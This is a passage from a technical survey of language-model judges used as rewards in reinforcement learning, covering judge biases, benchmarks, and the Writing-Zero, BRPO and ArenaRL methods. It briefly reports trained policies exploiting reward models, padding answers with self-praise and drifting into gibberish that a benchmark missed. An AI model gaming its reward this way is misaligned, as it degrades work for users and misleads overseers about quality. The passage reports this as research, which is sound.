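Researchers isolate position bias by showing a judge the same pair of answers in both orders. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, it has reversed its preference, and the content did not decide the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs this way. When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of pairs with a reversal ranged from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

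A high reversal rate can come from noise as well as bias, because a judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice in half of all pairs. Noise favours both positions equally, so the direction of the reversals distinguishes it from bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports this direction for three judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries.

| Judge | Pairs where one position won twice | Share won by the second position |
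|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 795 | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 300 | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 106 | 64.2% |

The direction of position bias can change for the same model. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second position here, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Anyone correcting for position bias should measure it with the prompt and the kind of text the training run will use.

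The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, then either average the two verdicts or count only consistent wins. Both versions double the number of calls, to 56 for a group of eight.

Recording reversals as ties loses little information. When a judge's choice changes with the order of the responses, one of its two verdicts is right and the other is wrong, so its accuracy over both orders is exactly 50%. Verdicts that stay the same in both orders are more accurate, but still often wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where the order made no difference.

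A remedy that needs fewer calls is to balance the order within a group. In a group of nine, each rollout has eight comparisons and can come first in four of them. A judge that always picked the first answer would then give every rollout four wins, so the policy would get no training signal from that group rather than a false one. This takes 36 calls, the same as judging each pair once. It removes the average effect of position but not the noise in single verdicts. The next section covers another correction, the position weighting in *Writing-Zero*.

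It may also be possible to make the second call only for doubtful pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* describes simple classifiers that use a judge's internal activations during the first comparison to predict whether swapping the answers would change its choice. The classifiers predicted this better than methods based on the judge's visible output, but they work only for judges whose weights are available.

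Pointwise judging also has order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored answers with a rubric, and reordering the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even gpt-oss-120b, which had the weakest average bias, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Shuffling the rubric's order between calls removes consistent bias without extra compute, though the scores still vary.

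### Length and style

Length bias is a preference for the longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. A clean test has to vary the length and keep the content the same. Tripathi and colleagues' elaborate rewrites come close, but they also added academic vocabulary and complicated sentences, so the 35% flip rate does not measure the effect of length alone.

Some of this bias toward length comes from human preferences. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. In 65% of the pairs, the story with more votes was also longer. Readers may enjoy longer stories, or better writers may write longer ones. The researchers removed pairs until the winner was longer as often as it was shorter, whether the difference in length was small or large.

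A scalar reward model, which scores stories one at a time, picked the longer story in most cases when trained on data that wasn't balanced for length. Its accuracy on the balanced test set stalled at about 70%. Balancing the training data removes the length bias, but it also leaves fewer examples and removes any real connection between length and quality.

A team that can't retrain its judge can put a length penalty in the reward, as *UniCreative* does, but someone then has to decide how long a good answer should be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests cutting answers to a fixed length before judging. This is easy and may work for factual answers, but it removes the ending of a story, so the policy would not be rewarded for writing a good one.

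Style is harder to correct for than length because a program can't count assertiveness the way it counts words. Specific criteria help if they direct the judge to the content. A model could also rewrite every rollout in the same plain style before the comparisons, which would take eight extra calls for a group of eight. But the rewriting might introduce errors, and it wouldn't work for creative writing, where the judge should also evaluate style.

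### A judge's own text and its relatives' text

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own text more than the quality justifies. Testing for this requires comparing the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers, because a judge may give its own answers a high win rate simply because they are better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited for a firm conclusion.

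Judges can also favour models that learned from them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies cases where one language model writes the training data for a smaller "student" and the same or a related model judges the student's answers. Two models count as related if one descends from the other or both belong to the same family. In the experiments, judges favoured the students of related models on several benchmarks. This bias is harder to notice than self-preference, because the judge and the student may have different names and come from different companies.

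Although all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, a judge's self-preference can still favour the ones that sound most like the judge. Training would then pull the policy toward the judge's habits. Self-preference more obviously damages evaluation. If the same model writes the policy's first training examples, supplies its rewards and then grades the result, the final score may partly measure how closely the policy resembles the judge.

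The usual precaution is to choose a final judge from an unrelated model family. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their set of judges partly because GPT models had written or edited the answers. Excluding related models can mean settling for a weaker judge, and it works only if it is known how the models are related. Many developers don't disclose which models produced their training data. Human verdicts on a sample of the answers avoid the problem but cost far more.

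### Cycles

A judge's preferences are *intransitive* if it prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. Researchers test for this by having a judge compare every pair in a set of three answers. Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B, after varying the order of the answers to limit position bias. Deciding each pair by coin toss would give intransitive verdicts in 25% of triples. A group of eight rollouts contains 56 triples, so about four to six would be intransitive at the measured rates.

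In the plainest case, a group contains only A, B and C, and C beats A. Each answer wins one of its two comparisons.

| Rollout | Beats | Loses to | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | C | A | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | A | B | 1/2 | 0 |

All three win rates equal the average, so the policy learns nothing from the request. The standard deviation is also zero, and programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. If a fourth answer D loses to all the others, the win rates become 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, with advantages of 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for D. The policy then learns to avoid answers like D, but not which of A, B and C to prefer.

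Some cycles come from noise in close comparisons, and repeating the comparisons can resolve them. The ranking method in *RRC*, described in the first section, relies on this. Other cycles can arise even when the judge applies its criteria without mistakes. Suppose it ranks three answers A > B > C for accuracy, B > C > A for style, and C > A > B for brevity, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria. Then A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and style, and C beats A on style and brevity, so repeating the comparisons gives the same cycle.

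Separate win rates for each criterion show where each answer does well or badly, but they don't determine which answer is best overall. Each of the three answers comes first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third, so all three again average 1/2. To choose between them, someone has to decide, for example, that accuracy counts for more than brevity.

Neither pointwise scores nor a single ranking of the whole group can form a cycle, but a ranking can still be inconsistent because the presence of one answer can affect the order of two others. Tripathi and colleagues had judges rank three answers, then replaced one with a different answer. The order of the two unchanged answers reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger Llama judge and 10.5% for the smaller one. When the replaced answer came first in the prompt, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%.

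### What judge benchmarks measure

A judge benchmark compares a judge's verdicts with known answers or with people's preferences. JudgeBench uses difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where one answer in each pair is correct and the other is wrong. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* scored no higher than 69% on JudgeBench, even on their consistent verdicts. The paper studied the judges' activations, which required models with accessible weights, and the strongest closed models may do better. In most of RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% rather than 50% and the results are not directly comparable with those from JudgeBench.

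A judge's score also depends heavily on which pairs the benchmark contains. In Sun and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b did far worse on RubricBench than on three general benchmarks. RubricBench is probably the better guide to how a judge will perform in training, because the rollouts in a training group are similar to one another and the policy may have learned to make weak answers look good.

Fein and colleagues tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories written by people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with readers' votes 73% of the time. Small models that the researchers trained on similar votes reached 78%.

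They also tested their scalar reward model on stories written by language models, which is closer to its use in training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model scored them. People then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt and preferred the higher-scoring one 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of so many stories should be much easier to tell apart than two random ones. A judge that does well on human writing may therefore be much less useful for ranking a policy's rollouts.

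Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, offer one explanation for why subjective tasks are hard to judge. A judge has to choose the right criteria as well as apply them carefully. The choice is obvious in mathematics, but in one of their story-writing examples, the judge had an 83% probability of evaluating originality next, while the person who labelled the pair had cared about details that a reader could verify. Hong and colleagues found that judges trained on people's short written reasons for their preferences were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate on subjective tasks than judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right.

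### TASTE, a hard case

Judgments about which research is worth doing are especially hard to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs. The researchers' own accuracy was an estimated 77%.

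The labels come from ten researchers, who scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to 45 research questions. At first, the researchers agreed about the better proposal only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The 77% is how often the scores of researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal. Another calculation gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs.

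With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance, and the other models' scores, which ranged from 41% to 59%, are consistent with guessing. Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Claude Opus 5, the newest of the 19, scored 51%.

The format made little difference. When Fable 5 scored proposals one at a time, its scores implied the right preference for 58% of the pairs. Instructions mattered more. Giving Fable 5 the rubric that the researchers had used raised its pairwise accuracy from 46% to 60%. Examples of the researchers' earlier verdicts helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3 reached 66% with both the rubric and examples, but Baig and colleagues noticed that models given examples often relied on crude shortcuts, such as favoring techniques that a researcher tended to like.

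Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts tended to be less accurate, even though the scores averaged both orders. Fable 5's probabilities moved by about 4 points after a swap and by about as much when the same prompt was repeated, so its shifts look like noise rather than position bias.

Judges also seem to make systematic errors when both proposals answer the same research question. Fable 5 was right on 31% of the 18 such pairs, well below chance, compared with 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Under the rubric, judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but their explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points on average.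 The sample is small, but the result matters for training because all the rollouts in a group answer the same request. Hiding the request is rarely an option in training, since following it is usually part of the task.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. These limits might explain part of the low accuracy, but judges in training usually work under similar ones because a training run needs so many verdicts.

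The models' overall verdicts also seem to neglect useful information in their judgments of novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five of them, in separate questions, which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The novelty judgments had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but almost none with the models' own overall verdicts. Those verdicts mostly followed the models' judgments of importance, which had a correlation of at most 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. For a task like this one, asking about each quality separately and learning the weights from human verdicts might give a better reward than asking which proposal is better overall.

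## One reference answer per group: Writing-Zero

In *Writing-Zero* (June 2025), Jia and colleagues at Alibaba cut the comparisons for a group of 16 rollouts from 120 to 15 by picking one rollout at random and comparing the others only with it. They trained a writing model this way, with a judge that writes its own criteria. The judge is no larger than the policy, since both started as Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model without chat training.

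### The DeepSeek method behind the judge

The judge's method, "self-principled critique tuning", comes from DeepSeek, which published it in April 2025. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write principles, meaning criteria for the request at hand, before scoring any answers. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles on a set of hard chat comparisons, scoring 76.1% without them and 75.9% with them. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led GPT-4o to a correct verdict, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Google's smaller Gemma-2-27B went from 59.1% without principles to 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones.

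That filter works only when the right verdict is already known, so it can't help with new requests. The DeepSeek team therefore trained the judge to write better principles. The judge reads a request and one or more answers, then writes principles, a critique and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. When there are several answers, the judge receives a reward of +1 if it gives the best one the highest score and −1 otherwise. Nothing rewards the principles directly, but training reinforces those that tend to come before correct verdicts. The finished judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, averaged 69.9 over several judge benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for a version that wrote no principles. The team left using it to train a policy for future work.

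### From 200,000 preferences to a writing judge

Jia and colleagues narrowed the method to writing tasks and to exactly two answers at a time. They started with about 200,000 in-house preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They scored the writing pairs with a scalar reward model trained on the full set, and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred answer scored high and well above the other. This filter removes many mislabelled pairs, but it also removes close comparisons, the kind the judge makes most often in training.

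The base model first had to learn the format. The researchers took 1,000 of the pairs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each one in both orders. Claude gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. The researchers kept the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, for a total of 1,000 fine-tuning examples.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO came next. A correct verdict earns +1 if the better answer leads by at least 2 points and proportionally less if the lead is smaller, so scores of 8.0 and 7.5 earn 0.25. A wrong verdict earns −1 and a tie 0. A separate format reward is +1 if both scores lie between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise. This trains the judge to spread its scores even when the answers are nearly equal. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much better one answer is, and the policy's training uses only which answer scored higher.

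The fine-tuned judge had its own position bias towards the second answer, although it had learned from Claude's verdicts. Training on pairs in both orders brought the average preference close to 50%, but single batches still swung either way. The researchers therefore gave less weight to correct verdicts for the position the judge favoured in that batch. If 60% of a batch's verdicts go to the first answer, a correct verdict for a first answer gets a weight of 0.8 and one for a second answer gets 1.2. This made the swings visibly smaller.

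During judge training, the program skipped any pair on which the judge's attempts were all right or all wrong, because identical rewards provide no training signal. In the later stages it skipped more than 95% of pairs, and the researchers stopped training before accuracy had levelled off.

### What the judge writes

The prompt supplies four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The judge names the type of request, adds its own criteria, compares the two answers on each criterion and assigns weights that add up to 100%. It then calculates a weighted average for each answer and writes the two results in a box that a program can read.

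In one published example, the task is to write an essay inspired by a story about two ants at a wall. One ant keeps climbing and falling, while the other walks around the wall and finds food. The first essay discusses perseverance and ingenuity. The second argues that process matters more than results, and never mentions the ants. The judge gave the first essay 10 for following instructions and 9.54 overall, and gave the second 2 for following instructions and 4.5 overall.

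The judge scored both essays for originality but gave originality no weight, and it totalled the first essay's weighted scores as 9.54 instead of 9.55. Neither error matters when one essay leads by five points, but a small error could decide a close comparison.

The judge writes its criteria after reading both answers, and some evidence suggests this helps. In *Open Rubric System*, a later paper by largely the same team, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a rubric judge on RewardBench 2. That judge scored 90.7 when it read both answers before writing criteria, and 86.2 when it wrote them from the request alone.

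### Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization

Jia and colleagues call their training method Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, or BRPO. With groups of 16, it handles each request as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares each of the other 15 with the reference and scores both answers.
4. A rollout that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1. Any other result gives −1.
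5. The program adds up the advantages. If the total is more than 9.6 above or below zero, which is 0.6 times 16, it drops the request.

The update then works as in GRPO, except that the program does not subtract the group's average or divide by its spread.

The published formula applies to all 16 rollouts, including the reference, which gets −1 because it can't beat itself. If the judge always agrees with a true ranking of the group from 1 (best) to 16 (worst), the result depends only on which rollout the program picks as the reference.

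| Rank of the reference | Rollouts with +1 | Rollouts with −1 | Total | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | −16 | dropped |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | −10 | dropped |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | −8 | kept |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 | kept |
| 13 | 12 | 4 | 8 | kept |
| 14 | 13 | 3 | 10 | dropped |
| 16 | 15 | 1 | 14 | dropped |

Writing-Zero drops requests to avoid learning from an unusual reference answer. A very strong or very weak reference gives almost every rollout the same advantage. So does a reference with a superficial feature that the judge overreacts to, and the policy might learn to copy or avoid that feature.

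With this ideal judge, the rule drops the request for 7 of the 16 possible references. In every group that remains, the best four rollouts all get +1, so the policy never learns which of them is best. Only a reference from among those four could separate them, and the rule drops all such groups. A real judge's mistakes make the cutoff less sharp but don't give the policy better information about its best answers.

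Without the dropping rule, a rollout's average advantage against all 15 possible opponents would be twice its win rate minus 1. One random reference therefore estimates the win rate with an eighth of the calls needed to compare every pair, although a single estimate is coarse, as Zhang and colleagues complain.

Jia and colleagues also considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the reference, but decided against it because the policy would soon surpass that answer, whereas a random rollout improves along with the policy. *Tournament Style RL* (2026) instead uses a small, fixed set of reference answers of varying quality, collected and ranked before training. A policy that surpasses the weaker references can still learn from the stronger ones, at least until it surpasses them all.

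### Whether the advantages average zero

Jia and colleagues state that BRPO's advantages have "zero expectation" even though the program doesn't subtract the group's average. The reasoning is that over many random draws, answer A is compared with reference B as often as answer B is compared with reference A. If A is better, the first comparison gives +1 and the second gives −1.

This works only if every comparison has a winner. BRPO gives −1 for a tie, whichever answer is the reference, and for a split vote when the judge compares the pair more than once. If a share t of comparisons has no clear winner, the non-reference rollouts average −t instead of zero, or −0.2 when 20% are undecided. The reference's own −1 lowers the group's average slightly further. In the table, the dropping rule happens to cancel this further drop because the totals of the kept groups run evenly from −8 to 8.

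With a single vote, the claim is roughly right if the judge has no position bias. The scores have decimals, so exact ties should be rare. The claim fails when the judge votes twice and a rollout must win both votes. If two answers are equally good and each vote is an independent coin toss, a rollout wins both votes a quarter of the time, and the average advantage is −0.5.

Undecided comparisons are common. The judge in *Open Rubric System* compares each pair in both orders and records "Same" if the verdicts conflict. The share of "Same" verdicts started at about 30% and reached 45% by step 70, compared with 6% to 21% on benchmark pairs. Counting these verdicts as losses would have made the average advantage about −0.3 at the start and −0.45 by step 70.

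The penalty falls only on undecided comparisons, so it can change which rollout training favours. A shift that was the same for every rollout would do little harm beyond adding noise. Suppose rollout X wins 40% of its comparisons and loses 60%, while rollout Y wins 30%, loses 20% and leaves the judge undecided in the other half. X averages −0.2 and Y −0.4, so training favours X, even though Y wins more often than it loses. If undecided comparisons counted as 0 instead of −1, Y would average +0.1. Jia and colleagues leave open which rule is better.

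*UniCreative* restores the zero average. Wei and colleagues compare each of six rollouts with its own random opponent from the group, then apply GRPO's usual subtraction and division. Their judge is no larger than their largest policy. The weakness is that opponents differ in strength, so a poor story can beat a worse one while a good story loses to a better one. This can't happen with a shared reference and a consistent judge.

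### A less accurate judge and a better policy

Jia and colleagues compared their judge with a scalar reward model trained on all 200,000 pairs. They used each to train a policy from Qwen3-32B-Base, with BRPO for the judge and GRPO for the reward model.

| | Scalar reward model | Writing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cultural and creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy on everyday writing | 62.8% | 54.8% |
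| Policy's score on the in-house test set | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Average length of the policy's answers | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of explanation and self-praise | 417 | 58 |

The judge was less accurate on both sets of writing pairs, but the policy trained with it scored one point higher on the in-house test, where the untrained base model scored 1.23. The judge's lower accuracy is not surprising, since it was trained on far fewer pairs and its training stopped early.

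Explanation and self-praise made up 22% of the average answer from the policy trained with the scalar model, and about 4% from the policy trained with the judge. The published examples of this come from a second pair of policies. In one, the request was for a text message to a friend after a breakup, using food as a metaphor. The policy trained with the scalar model wrote the message and then explained how well it balanced empathy with respect for boundaries, while the policy trained with the judge wrote only the message.

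The public benchmark, WritingBench, gave the opposite result. Jia and colleagues report that the policy trained with the scalar model had begun to write gibberish and that WritingBench did not detect this. That is plausible, but their own test has weaknesses too. It scores answers with another scalar reward model, which they trained on human preferences about answers to the same 211 requests. They report that this model agrees well with people but give no figure.

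They also asked people to compare the second pair of policies' answers to 166 requests. Both policies started from an in-house model that had already learned to write from examples. The one trained with the judge is called Writing-R1.

| Writing-R1 compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model it started from | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| The version trained with the scalar model | 28 | 120 | 18 |

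People clearly preferred Writing-R1 to the model it started from. The evidence that the judge trained a better policy than the scalar model did is much weaker. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur nearly one time in five.

If the finding is real, the scalar model's mistakes may have been easier for the policy to exploit. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure this, because the policy can learn to write answers unlike any in the set. The training method may also have contributed. In a group of 16, GRPO can give a single outlier an advantage of up to 3.87, whereas BRPO never gives more than 1, so one answer that the reward model scores far too highly can have more influence under GRPO. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changed the source of the reward and the training method together. A BRPO run that gave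 each answer +1 or −1 by comparing its scalar score with that of a random reference answer would have helped.

*Open Rubric System* includes a better-controlled test, though its judge and policy are both 235-billion-parameter models. The researchers changed only the reward between training runs. Their judge also compares each rollout with a reference, but it scores the difference from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and a program takes the weighted average. The policy averaged 68.4 over five benchmarks with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with the rubric judge scoring answers one at a time, and 71.3 with the same judge comparing them. Most of the gain over the scalar model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing and on which the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The result favours comparison, but it doesn't explain how a less accurate judge could train a better policy,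 because this judge was also more accurate than the open scalar models on standard tests.

Almost everything in the *Writing-Zero* experiments, including the preference data, the training requests and the main test set, is mainly in Chinese and in-house, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments exactly. The judge seems to work beyond Chinese, since it scored 87.4% on the English benchmark RewardBench after training only on Chinese writing.

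### Several votes on the same comparison

A program can also combine several verdicts on the same pair into a more accurate one. Sampling a scalar reward model repeatedly doesn't help, because it returns the same number every time. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek add up the scores from DeepSeek-GRM's samples, which also gives a finer scale than whole numbers from 1 to 10. The model's benchmark average rose from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. It reached 72.8 when a second model selected the more reliable half of the 32 critiques.

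The *Writing-Zero* judge gained less from voting than DeepSeek-GRM on one of its two writing sets and about as much on the other. With eight votes, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.2% on cultural and creative writing and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday writing. If each vote on every pair had an independent 57.5% chance of being right, eight votes would reach about 66%. Most of the judge's errors must therefore recur from one vote to the next, and more votes can't remove them. Some may not be errors, since the recorded preference in a writing pair can reflect one reader's taste.

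When training the policy, Jia and colleagues also tried two votes per comparison, which doubles the number of judge calls. The policy's score rose from 3.84 to 3.86 on their test set and from 8.29 to 8.35 on WritingBench. Gains this small could be due to chance. The second vote also made the reward stricter, because a rollout had to beat the reference twice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a more accurate judge.

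## Tournaments among a model's own answers: ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO

Writing-Zero compares every rollout with one reference, which gives little information about which of the best rollouts is better. A tournament adds a few more comparisons between the strong rollouts and ranks the whole group. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba used tournaments in ArenaRL, a method for training agents, which here means language models that call tools, such as a map service or a search engine, before they answer.

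### When the noise is as large as the differences

Zhang and colleagues designed ArenaRL to avoid "discriminative collapse", their term for the bunching of pointwise scores described in the first section. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1, and its scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. Early in training, the true quality of eight rollouts might have a standard deviation of 0.10. Later this spread shrinks, but the noise in the judge's scores stays the same.

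The last column of the table shows how often an answer gets a positive advantage if its true quality is one standard deviation above the group's average. The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| True spread | Judge noise | Noise as a share of score variance | Positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 80% | 70% |

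*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) also compares true spread with judge noise to measure how reliable GRPO's advantages are. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the policy learns as strongly from a group whose scores are 80% noise as from one whose scores are 4% noise.

One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this improved both the quality and the variety of a policy's answers when the reward was noisy. Results were less encouraging in *RankBuffer* (2026), which compares many reward methods using the same policy and judge. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division, averaged 45.6 over four benchmarks, against 53.1 for ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO also treats long answers differently, so the division may not explain the whole gap.

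How much the scores bunch also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two gpt-oss models used most of the scale, while two Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10. The judges in ArenaRL, Tournament-GRPO and *RankBuffer* are all Qwen models, so pointwise scoring might do better against tournaments if the judge came from another family.

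### A judge that reads the whole trajectory

ArenaRL's judge compares trajectories, which contain the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final answer. For travel planning, the judge scores the path to the answer on breadth, relevance and detail, and the answer on relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity. Each score runs from 0 to 10. The average path score counts for 60% of the total and the average answer score for 40%.

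These weights can decide a match. Suppose trajectory A scores 8 for its path and 7 for its answer, for a total of 7.6, while B scores 6 and 9, for a total of 7.2. A wins, although the traveller sees only the answer and would prefer B's. The weighting makes sense if careful research makes an answer more trustworthy in ways that the judge can't detect from the answer alone. For research reports, the path and the answer count equally, and for writing, the answer counts for 60%.

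Zhang and colleagues say the judge also checks the logic of the agent's reasoning, but the path score in the travel prompt covers only the tool calls.

Every match takes two calls, one for each order of the two trajectories.

### Five ways to rank eight rollouts

Comparing all pairs in a group of eight rollouts takes 28 matches, and the rollouts are then ranked by win rate. Zhang and colleagues use this ranking as the standard for judging four schemes that need fewer matches.

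The scheme that takes the least compute uses one anchor. The policy generates the anchor rollout by always choosing the most probable next token, and generates the other seven with the usual randomness. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor, which takes seven matches. Writing-Zero records only whether a rollout beat its reference, but this scheme ranks the seven by the scores they received. The anchor's place depends on its average score over all seven matches. The judge never compares the seven with each other, so it can miss small differences between them.

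ArenaRL adopted seeded single elimination, which starts with the same seven matches and uses the results to set a provisional order, or seeding, for a knockout tournament. In the first round, seed 1 meets seed 8, 2 meets 7, 3 meets 6, and 4 meets 5. Two semi-finals and a final bring the total to 14 matches. The top two seeds can meet only in the final. The champion ranks first and the losing finalist second. The semi-final losers rank third and fourth, and the first-round losers fifth to eighth. Accumulated scores decide the order within each of these two groups.

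The seeding matters because a knockout tournament compares few pairs. If noise in the anchor matches puts the second-best rollout in eighth place, it meets the top seed in the first round and, if it loses, can finish no higher than fifth. Ties are another weak point because, in the published pseudocode, the rollout listed second wins when scores are equal, and in the first round that rollout is always the lower seed.

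Double elimination starts from random pairings and removes a rollout after two losses, which also takes about 14 matches. The Swiss system keeps every rollout for all three rounds. Each round has four matches between rollouts with the same record so far, for a total of 12 matches. The number of wins determines the ranking, and the total wins of a rollout's opponents break ties.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-8B, on example trajectories, then trained it separately with each scheme. They tested it on 250 travel requests, 50 of each of five types. Two judges, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, compared the policy's trajectories with those of stronger closed models. The win rates leave out ties. Before training with any of the schemes, the policy won 16.4% of the time.

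| Scheme | Matches | Judge calls | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| One anchor | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |

Seeded elimination did nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half the matches. But with 250 requests, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so even the gap between first and last place is uncertain. Seeded elimination's lead over the single anchor comes entirely from one type of request, finding places near a given location, where it won 69.9% and the anchor scheme 41.3%. On the other four types, the anchor scheme averaged 24.4% and seeded elimination 23.2%.

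The paper also states that seeded elimination estimates advantages nearly as accurately as comparing all pairs. The experiment doesn't measure this accuracy directly, because it compares the trained policies rather than the rankings. Two substantially different rankings could still train policies of similar quality.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses even fewer matches. It splits a group into random pairs, so eight rollouts need only four. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the update excludes tied rollouts.

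### From ranks to advantages

ArenaRL turns the final order into evenly spaced rewards. With the best rollout at rank 0 and the worst at rank N − 1, the reward is

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

GRPO's usual subtraction and division follow. For a group of eight, the advantages are always these:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

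If the second-best rollout loses to the best one in the first round, it gets at most −0.22 instead of 1.09, so training makes a good answer slightly less likely.

The fixed values stop a single extreme score from dominating a group. But like win rates, they turn noise into full-sized advantages when the rollouts are equally good. The case for ArenaRL therefore depends on the judge's comparisons being less noisy than its scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the noise in pointwise scores but not in the tournament rankings.

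Some evidence suggests that ranks help even without any comparisons. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, took the scores of two scalar reward models, kept only the order within each group and applied the same evenly spaced rewards. The resulting policies wrote better in most of the areas they tested. Scores from scalar reward models have no upper or lower limit, so the problem there was that they can spread very widely, rather than bunch together.

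### ArenaRL's results

The main experiments used Qwen3-Max, which is much larger than the policy, as the training judge. The pointwise baseline used the same judge with GRPO. The travel and research columns show percentage win rates against trajectories from closed models, and the writing column shows an average score over three public benchmarks.

| | Travel | Research | Valid research answers | Writing |
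|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% | 72.2 |
| Pointwise GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% | 80.3 |

ArenaRL's travel score is higher here than in the comparison of schemes because the groups were larger. With seeded elimination, the policy's win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. A larger group is more likely to include at least one very good plan that the policy can learn from.

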